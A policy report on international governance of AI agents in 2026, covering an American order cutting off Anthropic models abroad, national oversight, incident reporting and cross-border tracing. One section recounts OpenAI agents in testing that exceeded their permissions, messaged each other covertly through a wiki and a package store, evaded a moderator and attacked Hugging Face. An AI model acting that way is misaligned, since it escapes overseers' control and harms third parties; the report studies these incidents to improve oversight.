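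The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers suddenly lost tools that used Fable 5, but it names none of them. Three days is also a short time for a hospital to build a new model into its work.

An agent can become dependent on a new model much faster than a hospital can, because some software adopts the latest model automatically. An agent that had switched to Fable 5 on 9 June would have failed at its next request on the Friday evening, unless its scaffolding could fall back on another model. The number of agents that failed this way is unknown. Automatic fallback is also risky, because an agent that switches models mid-task skips the checks that Greenberg Traurig advises companies to make first, which cover data rules, promises to customers and testing requirements.

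Britain's AI Security Institute, a leading tester of advanced models, suffered the clearest loss of any allied institution. It was evaluating both models when the order cut off its access, which interrupted its search for weaknesses like the one that had prompted the order.

Customers may also have had little right to compensation. Spencer Fane points out that software contracts usually give refunds for short outages and let customers cancel after long ones, but an 18-day suspension falls between the two.

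### Britain and the G7 ask for access

The British government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one.

At their summit in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States, either countries or companies, access to advanced American models, according to Stargardter, in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. President Macron of France argued that broader access was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. He called the order "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported, but thought it good that American officials recognised the dangers of advanced models. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

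Other leaders were more conciliatory or had different worries. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he hoped for close coordination with Washington. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the risk when critical infrastructure depends on a single provider. That risk would remain even if Washington never issued another order, because a provider can also fail or withdraw a model for its own reasons.

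The summit did not create the scheme. The leaders' joint statement asked officials to study how advanced AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, and Macron said only that he expected progress on access in the coming weeks. The department exempted "certain trusted partners" on 26 June, but the approved organisations were American. Anthropic was still discussing access for its foreign partners when the controls ended four days later.

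Some allies were still waiting in September. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 that month after long negotiations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had released a successor, Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to the British institute. No export order covered the models at the time, so a government that wants early access to American models may have to persuade the companies as well as Washington.

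Some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch" and called for European AI, although the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would not cover AI models themselves.

### How much control over agents abroad?

If the German manufacturer's purchasing agent had used Fable 5, one letter from the US government to Anthropic would have disabled the agent's model in Ireland within hours, and neither the Irish nor the German government would have had a say. The shutdown is the strongest evidence so far that authority over a model provider can matter more than authority over the building where the model runs.

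But the order left agents free to use other models, and the manufacturer could have moved its valve-buying agent to Opus 4.8 the same evening with little effect on its work. The change would have mattered more to a security team that needed Mythos 5's unusual ability to find software flaws.

The case also leaves open what happens when a provider fights an order. Anthropic disagreed but complied at once and negotiated. Legion dropped its lawsuit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge decided whether using a model is an export. A provider could sue next time, but it would have to obey the order or risk prosecution unless a court quickly suspended the order. Even an unlawful order could therefore keep a model offline for weeks.

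A foreign provider would be harder to control. Lutnick's threats worked because Anthropic's business is in the United States. The department has no similar power over France's Mistral, though it could try to pressure the company through any American chips or cloud services it uses.

Open-weight models are harder for the department to control. According to Anthropic, anyone who wanted the capability described in the Amazon report could have downloaded Kimi K2.7 at any time during the 18 days. The department would also struggle to restrict an American open-weight model, because the export regulations exempt widely published software.

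The shutdown cut off Americans along with everyone else, which probably helped to end it. Rozenshtein notes that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry. Greenberg Traurig now advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If providers build such checks, Washington could cut off only foreigners and would face much less pressure at home to restore the service.

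## Is the oversight of agents splitting into separate national systems?

Governments test AI models separately and seldom have to tell each other when an agent causes harm. They agree more on what an agent is and how to control it, and Chinese and American engineers still work in some of the same standards bodies. Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 exposed serious coordination failures, but most of the known delay arose within and between companies and had little to do with conflicting national laws.

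### Four signs of fragmentation

Every country has its own laws, so different laws alone are weak evidence that oversight is fragmenting. Fragmentation becomes costly when one country's work is of no use in another. Four signs of it are fairly easy to observe:

- Governments define agents so differently that the same software has duties in one country and none in another.
- Authorities do not accept each other's test results.
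- Authorities do not share incident reports.
- Agents built for one technical protocol cannot communicate with agents built for another.

The table covers the first three. Companies write most of the protocols, which are discussed separately below.

| | China | Russia | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal category** | Agents have their own policy guidance | Agents fall under the AI law only through large models | Agents count as AI systems | No general AI law, but a government standards project on agents |
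| **Testing** | Filing and testing planned for agents in sensitive sectors | Draft rules for tests of Russian law and "cultural context" | Companies assess their systems, and the AI Office can evaluate large models | Voluntary government tests and company-hired auditors |
| **Incident reports** | To Chinese regulators, under the policy guidance | No separate duty for agents in the AI law | To the AI Office or a national authority | Not among the dated commitments in the White House Accord |

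Oversight is least divided in how it defines an agent. The EU's data protection supervisor describes agentic AI as systems that act with limited human interaction to fulfil "goals rather than isolated tasks" (quoted in Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, *Beyond Predictable Paths*, 2026). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an agent as a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, uses tools and needs relatively little human intervention. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government, require a loop of planning, acting and observing the result. All three definitions include the German manufacturer's purchasing agent and exclude a program that translates a page in one step.

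The legal categories differ more. Russia's AI law covers only models with at least 1 billion parameters, so an agent built on a model with 500 million falls outside it but can still fall under the EU's AI Act.

Singapore's and China's policies on agents both rely on limited permissions and human decisions, although the two governments have very different views on what an agent may read or write. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agents that advises companies to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment, decide when a person must approve an action, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. For the valve order, the manufacturer might restrict the agent to approved translation services and have an employee confirm the payment.

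### Separate tests and the White House Accord

Governments' access to unreleased models depends largely on deals between individual governments and companies. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). That month, the European Commission was negotiating with OpenAI over a model that can find software flaws, and was still pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The EU AI Office's new enforcement powers include requesting access to models (The Next Web), so it now depends less on the companies' goodwill.

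The United States still relies on voluntary commitments. In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has now promised:

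- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the accord sets no date for finishing the audit. None of the dated commitments requires a company to share its audit with a foreign regulator. A company could offer the audit to European officials as evidence, but they would not have to accept it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering giving the accord legal force.

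They would also need to know how the tests worked. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump in September to publish the government's framework for reviewing advanced models, and objected to a confidential process. Secrecy can stop attackers from learning about a model's weaknesses, but it also makes the results hard for other governments to use. Even public tests may produce different results. The World Internet Conference notes that a model's results can depend on the risk categories, benchmarks and tasks that testers choose.

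Several governments are trying to make their tests comparable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes American, British and EU bodies, ran a joint exercise on testing agents in 2025 and published areas of agreement on automated tests in February 2026. China and Russia were not founding members. The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments a common scientific reference. It lists China and the EU, but not the United States or Russia, among those that nominated its advisers.

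The political forums are moving further apart. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) says the American delegation used the February 2026 summit to promote the "rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". Five months later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Governments still have a wider forum in the United Nations, which held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance that July, but these discussions do not require any country to accept another's tests.

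### How 24 countries rate

The World Internet Conference's report is the broadest recent comparison of national preparations. It covers 24 countries, including China, the United States, France, Germany and Italy, but not Russia. The researchers asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, using public information up to 31 August 2026, and grouped the answers into 22 indicators. They gave each country a tier from S (the highest) to D on each indicator and counted S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". They did not give any country an overall score or ranking.

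| Indicator | Minimum for tier A | Countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in international mechanisms | Multilateral talks, the main international AI standards committee and one other form of engagement | More than half |
| Agents' permissions, responsibility and traceability | Official requirements for agents, with limits on permissions or human oversight, and a regulator's action on a specific agent product | About a third |
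| Mutual recognition, disputes and cross-border enforcement | Cooperation with another country on an AI case, a ruling on a foreign provider, and a process for disputes or market access | Fewer than 30% |
| Sharing risk information and joint exercises | A multinational exercise involving AI, and a sharing agreement or joint warning | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and a record of handling a real incident | About a quarter |

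Governments attend meetings more often than they exchange information or hold joint emergency exercises. High-income countries did better overall, but the researchers found that income does not fully explain the differences.

The figure for cross-border enforcement probably overstates how far countries accept each other's tests. A country can reach tier A on that indicator without recognising any foreign certificate. Only tier S requires mutual recognition, and this is judged by whether the national accreditation body has joined a general international arrangement, not by whether regulators accept foreign tests of AI.

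More fundamentally, the ratings measure how prepared countries are, not whether their rules are compatible. Two countries could both earn an S for their rules on agents even if no agent could comply with both sets. The method may also favour China's filing system over American voluntary commitments, because the criteria reward official action. Chinese companies and institutions contributed heavily to the report, alongside researchers from Cambridge and Munich. The report's researchers also answered "no" whenever they could not find evidence, which penalises governments that publish little.

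### Two agent incidents in 2026

*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares two incidents involving OpenAI's agents to the way people communicate after a disaster. Simon, who works in Microsoft's security division, relied on published investigations because the agents' full records are not public.

The first incident began in May. OpenAI's agents were assigned timed research tasks and were permitted only to read the internet. They found an old feature of DseWiki, a German-language programming site that people had edited only about 20 times in ten years, and used it to write messages to each other. The agents made roughly 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names to share answers and ways around their restrictions. When the site's moderator started deleting pages in alphabetical order, agents made backup pages whose names began with "ZZZ".

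The second incident was the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and meant to keep the agents apart. One agent noticed that it could leave messages in the directory names of a shared store of software packages. The agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and one agent came to direct hundreds of others.

Coordination failed first inside OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that one team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how important those observations were. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day.

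The companies then controlled what outsiders could learn. On 24 July Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. The report appeared on 26 August, the same day that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation. But they had worked on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Simon adds that the richest data is still not public and that OpenAI has acknowledged there is no agreed standard for disclosing such behaviour.

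Governments played a smaller part. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about DseWiki but would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". In the United States, Alabama opened an official investigation, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026).

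These incidents do not show that different national laws caused the delay. OpenAI could have connected its own team's observations in May without permission from any foreign authority. A single world regulator would also have had to wait for OpenAI to notice and report what its agents were doing.

### Simon's proposed remedy

Simon proposes a standard procedure that AI companies, cloud providers and regulators would agree on before the next incident. It would define what they must report, require them to preserve evidence, and set out when independent investigators can see that evidence. In earlier work on large cyberattacks, Simon also calls for a designated coordinating authority. OpenAI has published its own disclosure framework, but other companies are not required to follow it.

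The model Simon recommends is a procedure that Israeli and Jordanian emergency services developed for sharing information on social media after an earthquake. In a related exercise, the team using social media found 95.45% of the simulated casualties and the other team found 86.36%. Those percentages would fit 21 and 19 casualties out of 22, so the difference may have been two people. The exercise also tested the use of social media rather than this procedure.

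Rescuers on both sides of a border want to find survivors, but an AI company may fear lawsuits, competitors or another export order if it reports quickly. A purely voluntary procedure would therefore probably fail in the cases where it mattered most. A legal duty to preserve evidence would help even if governments could not agree on the rest of the procedure.

cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* makes a similar point about independence. The German think tank notes that public knowledge of the attack depended on two companies' willingness to disclose it, and contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. The comparison is apt because OpenAI's agents were also in testing. It is not yet clear whether the AI Office has the mandate and resources for such work.

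### Incident reports in different places

Even within the EU, reports of the same incident can go to different authorities. Suppose a German company uses an American model to build an agent that screens job applicants, and an attacker manipulates it into rejecting qualified people. The company would normally report a serious incident to a national authority under Article 73 of the AI Act, while the model's provider might have to report to the AI Office under Article 55. Officials can share the information, but they first have to recognise that the reports concern the same event. If the American provider had also built the agent, both reports could go to the AI Office.

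Reporting formats are starting to converge. In draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) said it would try to align its system with the OECD's reporting framework "wherever possible". The World Internet Conference recommends drawing on the same framework, although China is not an OECD member. It suggests a few common fields, such as the systems involved and the type and severity of harm.

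A common reporting form would not be enough for agents. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts and found no standard for reporting attacks on agents. They recommend recording an agent's tool calls, its memory and the other agents it gave work to, because an attack may develop over many steps. The AI Act's logging rules do not specify these details, and companies may delete most logs after six months. If an attacker planted a false supplier in an agent's memory in January and used it in August, the logs from January could already have been deleted.

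Sharing full reports across borders would create risks. A report may contain personal data or trade secrets, and experts warn that attackers could target the reporting system. A government might also use a foreign report to exploit a flaw before the company has fixed it. Authorities could reduce these risks by quickly sharing a short warning and restricting access to the full logs.

The OECD's incident database shows the need for a common definition. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face and four other platforms. The entry that mentions Alabama also covers models from Meta and Anthropic. AI wrote both summaries, and readers cannot easily tell how many separate incidents they describe.

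### Rival agent protocols

A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages. Two of the best-known agent protocols come from American companies. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects an agent to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, now under the Linux Foundation, lets agents from different developers find each other and exchange work. China's counterpart is the Agent Interconnection Protocol.

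The Chinese and American approaches differ most in how they fit into government policy. China wants to combine its protocol with its planned platforms for registering agents. The American protocols let companies choose how to check the other party's identity. In Agent2Agent, for example, an agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills and how to log in, but no government has to approve the card.

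Suppose the German manufacturer's agent uses Google's protocol and the Chinese valve supplier's sales agent uses the Chinese one. A translation program could fairly easily convert a request for 500 valves from one format to the other, but it could not give the German agent a Chinese registration if the supplier insisted on one. The companies would then need China to legally recognise a foreign agent's identity.

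Some standards work already crosses national lines. Huawei and Lenovo, for example, belong to the Linux Foundation's agent standards association. Pustozerova and colleagues list further work at the Internet Engineering Task Force and at Ecma, an industry standards body, but say that the requirements of the emerging standards are not yet settled. Developers can also support more than one protocol, as many programs support several file formats. The protocols are therefore better evidence of a possible split than of one that has already happened.

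### Does fragmentation do harm?

Separate national systems could plausibly lead to duplicated testing, slower responses and *regulatory arbitrage*, in which a company moves to a country with weaker rules. The evidence that governments differ is much stronger than the evidence that these differences have caused harm.

- **Duplicated testing.** American, British and European bodies all want to test the same models, and Russia and China plan tests of their own. Some repetition is useful because a second tester may find a flaw that the first missed. The waste comes from repeating routine tests to satisfy different paperwork, and there is little public evidence of how much that costs.
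- **Slow responses.** Separate reporting systems could delay a warning when an agent attacks targets in several countries. The OpenAI incidents are weak evidence of this because the longest known delay began inside the company.
- **Regulatory arbitrage.** Manus's move to Singapore is a weak example, because Chinese companies have made such moves mainly for political reasons and not to escape safety rules. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, so companies had few strict rules to escape. Arbitrage could become more common once the EU's postponed duties apply.

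There is also a good case for having several systems, because nobody yet knows how best to supervise agents and governments can learn from each other's attempts. Singapore's voluntary advice, South Korea's emergency shutdown and the EU's rules for high-risk systems are quite different experiments. But governments can learn from them only if they count incidents in roughly the same way and publish the results.

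The other argument is that no state should control every agent. During the American shutdown of June 2026, users could switch to other companies' models, so having separate suppliers protected them more directly than having separate regulators. But a single world authority able to stop any model could have blocked those alternatives too, making a mistaken order much harder to escape.

Reid and colleagues describe a middle position for agents on the open internet, where several bodies share governance and no central authority exists. They expect safety to depend on shared frameworks and public infrastructure. Governments could therefore keep different rules on censorship, privacy and high-risk uses while agreeing on a common format for incident reports. Aviation has worked this way for decades, with countries keeping their own regulators and investigators but exchanging accident reports.

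## How could states cooperate in tracing and stopping agents?

Governments could limit their own power to cut off foreign customers, share evidence about agents, or recognise each other's agent identities. Most of these proposals would work only among allies, because each government would have to trust another's courts or promises. China, Russia, the EU and the United States could probably all agree to much smaller steps, such as setting up contact points and warning each other about dangerous agents. Their past conduct suggests that they would use these channels for accidents but neglect them in a political crisis.

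| Proposal | What a state would give up | Who could take part | What would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American rules on cut-offs | Washington's freedom to act without warning | The United States and its allies | Reputation at first, perhaps a statute later |
| A framework among democracies | Some freedom over how sanctions affect digital services | Democracies | Nothing specified |
| CLOUD Act agreements | Control over some foreign demands for data | The United States and governments whose legal systems it trusts | Providers' objections, and either side's right to withdraw |
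| UN cybercrime convention | Some freedom to ignore requests for evidence | Any state | Mainly review by other members |
| Recognising foreign agent identities | Some control over who can trace residents | States that trust each other's courts | National courts |
| UN Global Mechanism | Very little | All UN members | Nothing beyond political pressure |
| US-China incident channel | Some secrecy about incidents | Two rivals | The wish to receive warnings in return |

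### Limits on cut-offs

Chavez argues that only Washington, not American companies, can reassure its allies. Under the proposed rules, the United States could cut off service to an ally only on certain grounds, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, stealing model weights or a serious security breach. It would normally name the law it was using, give notice and let the ally fix the problem. It would also try lesser steps first, such as slowing the service, and keep AI systems running where hospitals and other essential services depend on them.

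These rules would have made the June 2026 order against Anthropic hard to justify, since it covered every foreigner and gave allies no notice. Chavez would allow faster action in an emergency, so much would depend on who decides what counts as an emergency. The listed grounds also fit misbehaving customers better than misbehaving agents. If a German company's agent attacked American networks by accident, the company would not have evaded sanctions or stolen anything. Allies would want to know in advance whether Washington could cut off that one agent, the whole company or every customer in Germany.

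The United States would give up surprise, and in return its partners would have to keep security commitments. China and Russia would get no protection.

A president could easily break such a promise if it existed only as policy. Chavez proposes first writing the limits into deals under the American AI Exports Program, which promotes American AI abroad, and later having Congress make them law. The United States used a stronger method with GPS. It stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to degrade it. The equivalent for AI would be a copy of the model that its developer cannot disable. Washington would probably refuse this for the most capable models, because whoever held the copy could remove its safeguards.

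Christakis wants limits that also bind other governments, since the EU's own sanctions led Microsoft to suspend services to Nayara Energy. Under this proposal, democracies would agree on how sanctions apply to digital services, set up a fast way for their authorities to contact each other, protect essential services and give affected customers basic due process. Christakis models the proposal on the OECD's principles on government access to data held by companies. It includes no court or penalties, and Christakis wrote in September 2025 that the political climate was poor for sweeping agreements.

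### Getting evidence from another country

The United States' CLOUD Act agreements with Britain and Australia are the most practical existing model for obtaining evidence across borders. They let investigators send an order directly to a provider in the other country instead of going through its government. The orders must concern serious crime and target a specific person or account. British orders may not target Americans or anyone in the United States, and American orders may not target people in Britain.

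If a British company's agent emptied customers' bank accounts, British police could use the agreement to get the agent's logs from an American model provider. The logs would help them trace the agent, but the agreement would not give them power to stop it.

The United States can make these agreements only with governments whose laws protect privacy and civil liberties well enough, which rules out China and Russia. The EU has no agreement either. Christakis reports that its talks with the United States began in 2019, advanced between March 2023 and October 2024, and then stalled. Chavez proposes a safeguard that might make an agreement easier for Europeans to accept. If the data belonged to a foreign public body or critical infrastructure operator, American investigators would normally have to ask that customer or its government before going to the provider.

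Rival states can also join the UN cybercrime convention. Russia started the campaign for it, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2024. China, Russia and the EU signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. Signing alone does not bind a state, and the convention takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification.

The convention requires its members to make hacking a crime, name a contact who is available around the clock, and help each other preserve and collect electronic evidence of serious crimes. An agent's logs would count as electronic evidence. The convention gives no state the right to investigate on another's territory, so it is consistent with how all four powers view enforcement. A state may also refuse a request that would harm its sovereignty or security, or one made to punish someone for their political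 opinions.

Human rights groups fear that governments will use the convention to pursue critics abroad, because it covers evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, including crimes that don't involve computers. The right to refuse requests reduces this danger, but it also lets a government protect a hacker it finds useful. The convention would therefore work best against criminals whom both governments want to catch.

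### Splitting knowledge of an agent's owner

Evidence that an agent caused harm is of limited use if nobody knows whose agent it is. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese identity system that hides an agent's owner from businesses but lets the authorities find out. The system's developer and officials from the institutions involved wrote the paper, and they planned a public launch in the third quarter of 2026. It works in four steps:

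1. **Identity check.** The owner proves their identity to the Ministry of Public Security, partly with a face scan. The ministry sends the State Information Center (SIC), which belongs to China's planning agency, a reference number and confirmation that the person is real. It does not send the name.
2. **Registration.** The owner registers the agent with SIC, along with a public key that others can use to check its digital signature. SIC issues a credential stating that a verified person is behind the agent.
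3. **Use.** When the agent contacts a service that requires proof, it produces a new one from the credential. The service checks the proof and keeps a record, but does not learn the owner's name.
4. **Tracing.** If the agent causes harm, a legal authority orders SIC to reveal the reference number for that agent. It then orders the ministry to reveal the name behind the number.

The ministry knows the owner's name and SIC knows the agent, but neither knows both, so a thief or corrupt official in one institution cannot link an agent to its owner. Businesses never receive the name, so they cannot sell or leak it. Companies that own agents go through the official business register instead of the ministry, and their identities are already mostly public.

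He and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Both institutions belong to one state, which can order them to cooperate. No technical barrier blocks an improper request, nobody has to tell the owner about a trace, and no oversight body can currently combine the two institutions' records to check for abuse. The trace may also name the wrong person, because someone who has passed the identity check once can register any number of agents for someone else.

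The same system can help stop an agent. At the formal request of an authorised agency, SIC can revoke the credentials of all of an owner's agents without learning who the owner is. Services that check credentials would then reject the agents at their next call. The agents could still use services that don't check credentials, and registration is currently voluntary. He and colleagues have not settled which agencies may request a revocation or how an owner could appeal.

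### Why an agent's identity stops at the border

Suppose the Chinese valve supplier uses a registered sales agent, which takes the German manufacturer's payment and disappears. The manufacturer has a record proving that the agent had a verified owner. But German police cannot give orders to SIC or the ministry, so they would need help from Chinese authorities. If the German agent had cheated the supplier instead, there would be no Chinese credential to help the supplier.

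The two countries could agree to recognise each other's credentials, but He and colleagues know of no such agreement for agents. They argue that a country with a strong rule of law must refuse tracing requests from a country without one, unless the request meets its own standards of due process. They predict that "the agent economy fragments at the rule-of-law boundary", and say this can be checked against future recognition agreements. They do not say which side of the boundary China is on.

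The prediction is plausible for agents owned by private individuals, where a trace could expose a dissident. It is less convincing for trade between companies. A German buyer can ask a Chinese supplier for its registered name, pay through a bank that holds the money until delivery, or insist on a deposit. Companies have long used such methods to trade with places whose courts they don't trust. Anonymous agents could therefore face much stricter border controls than agents that openly represent a known company.

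The split would be more trustworthy if the two halves were kept in different countries. Neither government could then trace an owner alone, but either could block a legitimate trace. Germany and France might accept that arrangement, while the United States and China almost certainly would not.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose registering agents under identified people or companies, with a "legal kill switch" that revokes an agent's authority. They point out that existing protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. A register could establish who is responsible within one country, but a court in another country might still hold someone else responsible.

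### Talks at the United Nations and between rivals

The UN Global Mechanism, the permanent forum on states' use of information and communications technologies, held its first substantive plenary in July 2026. It suits rival states because every UN member can take part and none has to give up much. But it works by consensus, so one government can block a decision, and it deals more with states' behaviour than with accidents in companies. The United States also opposes calling existing law insufficient, which leaves little room for a new treaty on agents.

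The more useful part of the UN's work may be its directory of contact points, which opened in 2024. More than 100 states have named diplomats or technical staff whom other governments can reach about a serious cyber incident. The directory is voluntary and was not designed for AI agents, but governments could use it if an agent attacked a power grid, since that would also be a cyber incident.

China and the United States are building a separate channel. Xiao (2026) reports in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that they held official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the Geneva delegations as mismatched because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials.

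Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume talks. The first round took place in September as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and hold another round by November (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The White House calls these "SI incidents" rather than "AI incidents", the term Beijing uses, only because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence".

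On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the U.S.-China channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. At the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

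The channel is still the most promising of these arrangements for rivals, because each side gives up only some secrecy and may receive a warning it needs. Its value depends on the missing details, such as whether the diplomats who answer the line can reach a model provider at night. If they cannot, an agent could finish its attack before anyone acts on the alert. The channel also excludes the EU and Russia, even though an incident that starts in China or the United States could easily harm them.

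### Would less dependence make cooperation easier?

A government can more easily accept another country's power to stop an agent if it can replace what it would lose. Two proposals are meant to provide this resilience without requiring each country to build everything itself.

Tanner and colleagues call their approach "managed interdependence". A government would examine each layer of AI, from minerals and chips to models and applications. It would ask whether a disruption there would block everything else, whether policy could improve the situation within three to five years, and whether there are other suppliers. If there are none, it would ask whether contracts or technical design could reduce the risk. The government would then diversify its suppliers and rely on alliances for the rest. For most countries, applications are the most realistic place to gain control, because a few rich companies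 dominate advanced chips and models.

*Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, also rejects self-sufficiency but puts more emphasis on collective bargaining by countries outside the main technology centers. "Agency" here means being able to make real choices, such as changing provider or setting conditions. Interoperability makes switching providers cheaper, and openness lets countries inspect and adapt what they use. Belli warns that open technology can still leave a country dependent if it lacks people who can modify or audit the technology. He proposes that countries pool their money and buy computing power together, with help from the UN and development banks.

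The two proposals agree on most practical measures and differ mainly in whom they expect a country to rely on. Tanner and colleagues advise Washington to offer allies the services they need instead of a complete American package, so their version suits countries comfortable with American suppliers. Belli's version suits a country like Brazil that wants leverage over both American and Chinese companies, but it requires governments with different interests to keep funding shared projects. Neither approach has an enforcement body, so a partner could leave when its priorities changed.

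Both would protect users from a cut-off, but they could also make dangerous agents harder to stop. If the German manufacturer can move its purchasing agent to another model in minutes, a criminal can move a harmful agent just as quickly. Open-weight models make the problem worse, and they are already widespread. By early 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models 818 million times from Hugging Face and American ones 601 million times, according to Tanner and colleagues. Countries that want easy switching therefore have more reason to work with the deployer's government, which can still order the company running the agent to stop it.

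### The smallest arrangement all four could accept

The four powers could agree on a procedure for warnings and leave their other disputes alone:

1. Each power names a contact who is available at all hours and can reach its main AI companies and network operators. The EU would need a central contact as well as national ones.
2. A government that learns of a dangerous agent operating from its territory warns the countries at risk. A victim can also send a notice to the country from which the agent seems to operate.
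3. The notice gives the time, the targets, the network addresses, the agent's behaviour and any identity credential it has shown.
4. The recipient acknowledges the notice, asks the companies involved to preserve their logs, and says whether it will act.

No government would have to name the agent's owner, accept blame, hand over evidence or obey a foreign order. Each would act only on its own territory and under its own law, which fits the Chinese and Russian doctrines. The EU could keep most personal data out of the notices, and the United States would not have to accept a new treaty. Much of this follows from voluntary norms that experts from 20 governments, including China, Russia, the United States and Germany, agreed on at the UN in 2015. Under one norm, states should respond to appropriate requests when an attack from their territory threatens another state's critical infrastructure.

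In the valve example, suppose the manufacturer's agent malfunctions and starts breaking into Chinese suppliers' websites. The Chinese contact sees that the traffic comes from Germany and alerts the German contact, who calls the manufacturer. The manufacturer shuts down the scaffolding within minutes, without anyone having to decide whether Chinese, German or American law governs the agent.

Nuclear safety offers an encouraging precedent. A few months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify other states of a nuclear accident that could harm them. China, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the EU's nuclear body, all belong to it. But the Chernobyl accident could not stay hidden for long, because its radiation set off alarms in Sweden. An agent's origin is much easier to conceal, and a government may not know of an incident until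 a company reports it.

Russia has a mixed record of responding to cyber warnings. In 2013 Russia and the United States agreed to use their nuclear crisis line for cyber incidents. The United States used it in 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the US election, though Russia denied any interference. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of a ransomware gang at the United States' request, but cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. Russia would probably respond to a notice about a criminal's AI agent when relations were tolerable, but deny involvement if the agent belonged to its intelligence services.

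China agreed in 2015 to respond to American requests for help with malicious cyber activity, but it has cut communication to show displeasure. It suspended several military channels in 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and refused a call from the American defense secretary in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. If China treated an AI channel the same way, the channel could be closed when the two countries most needed it. Technical staff should therefore run it separately from political talks.

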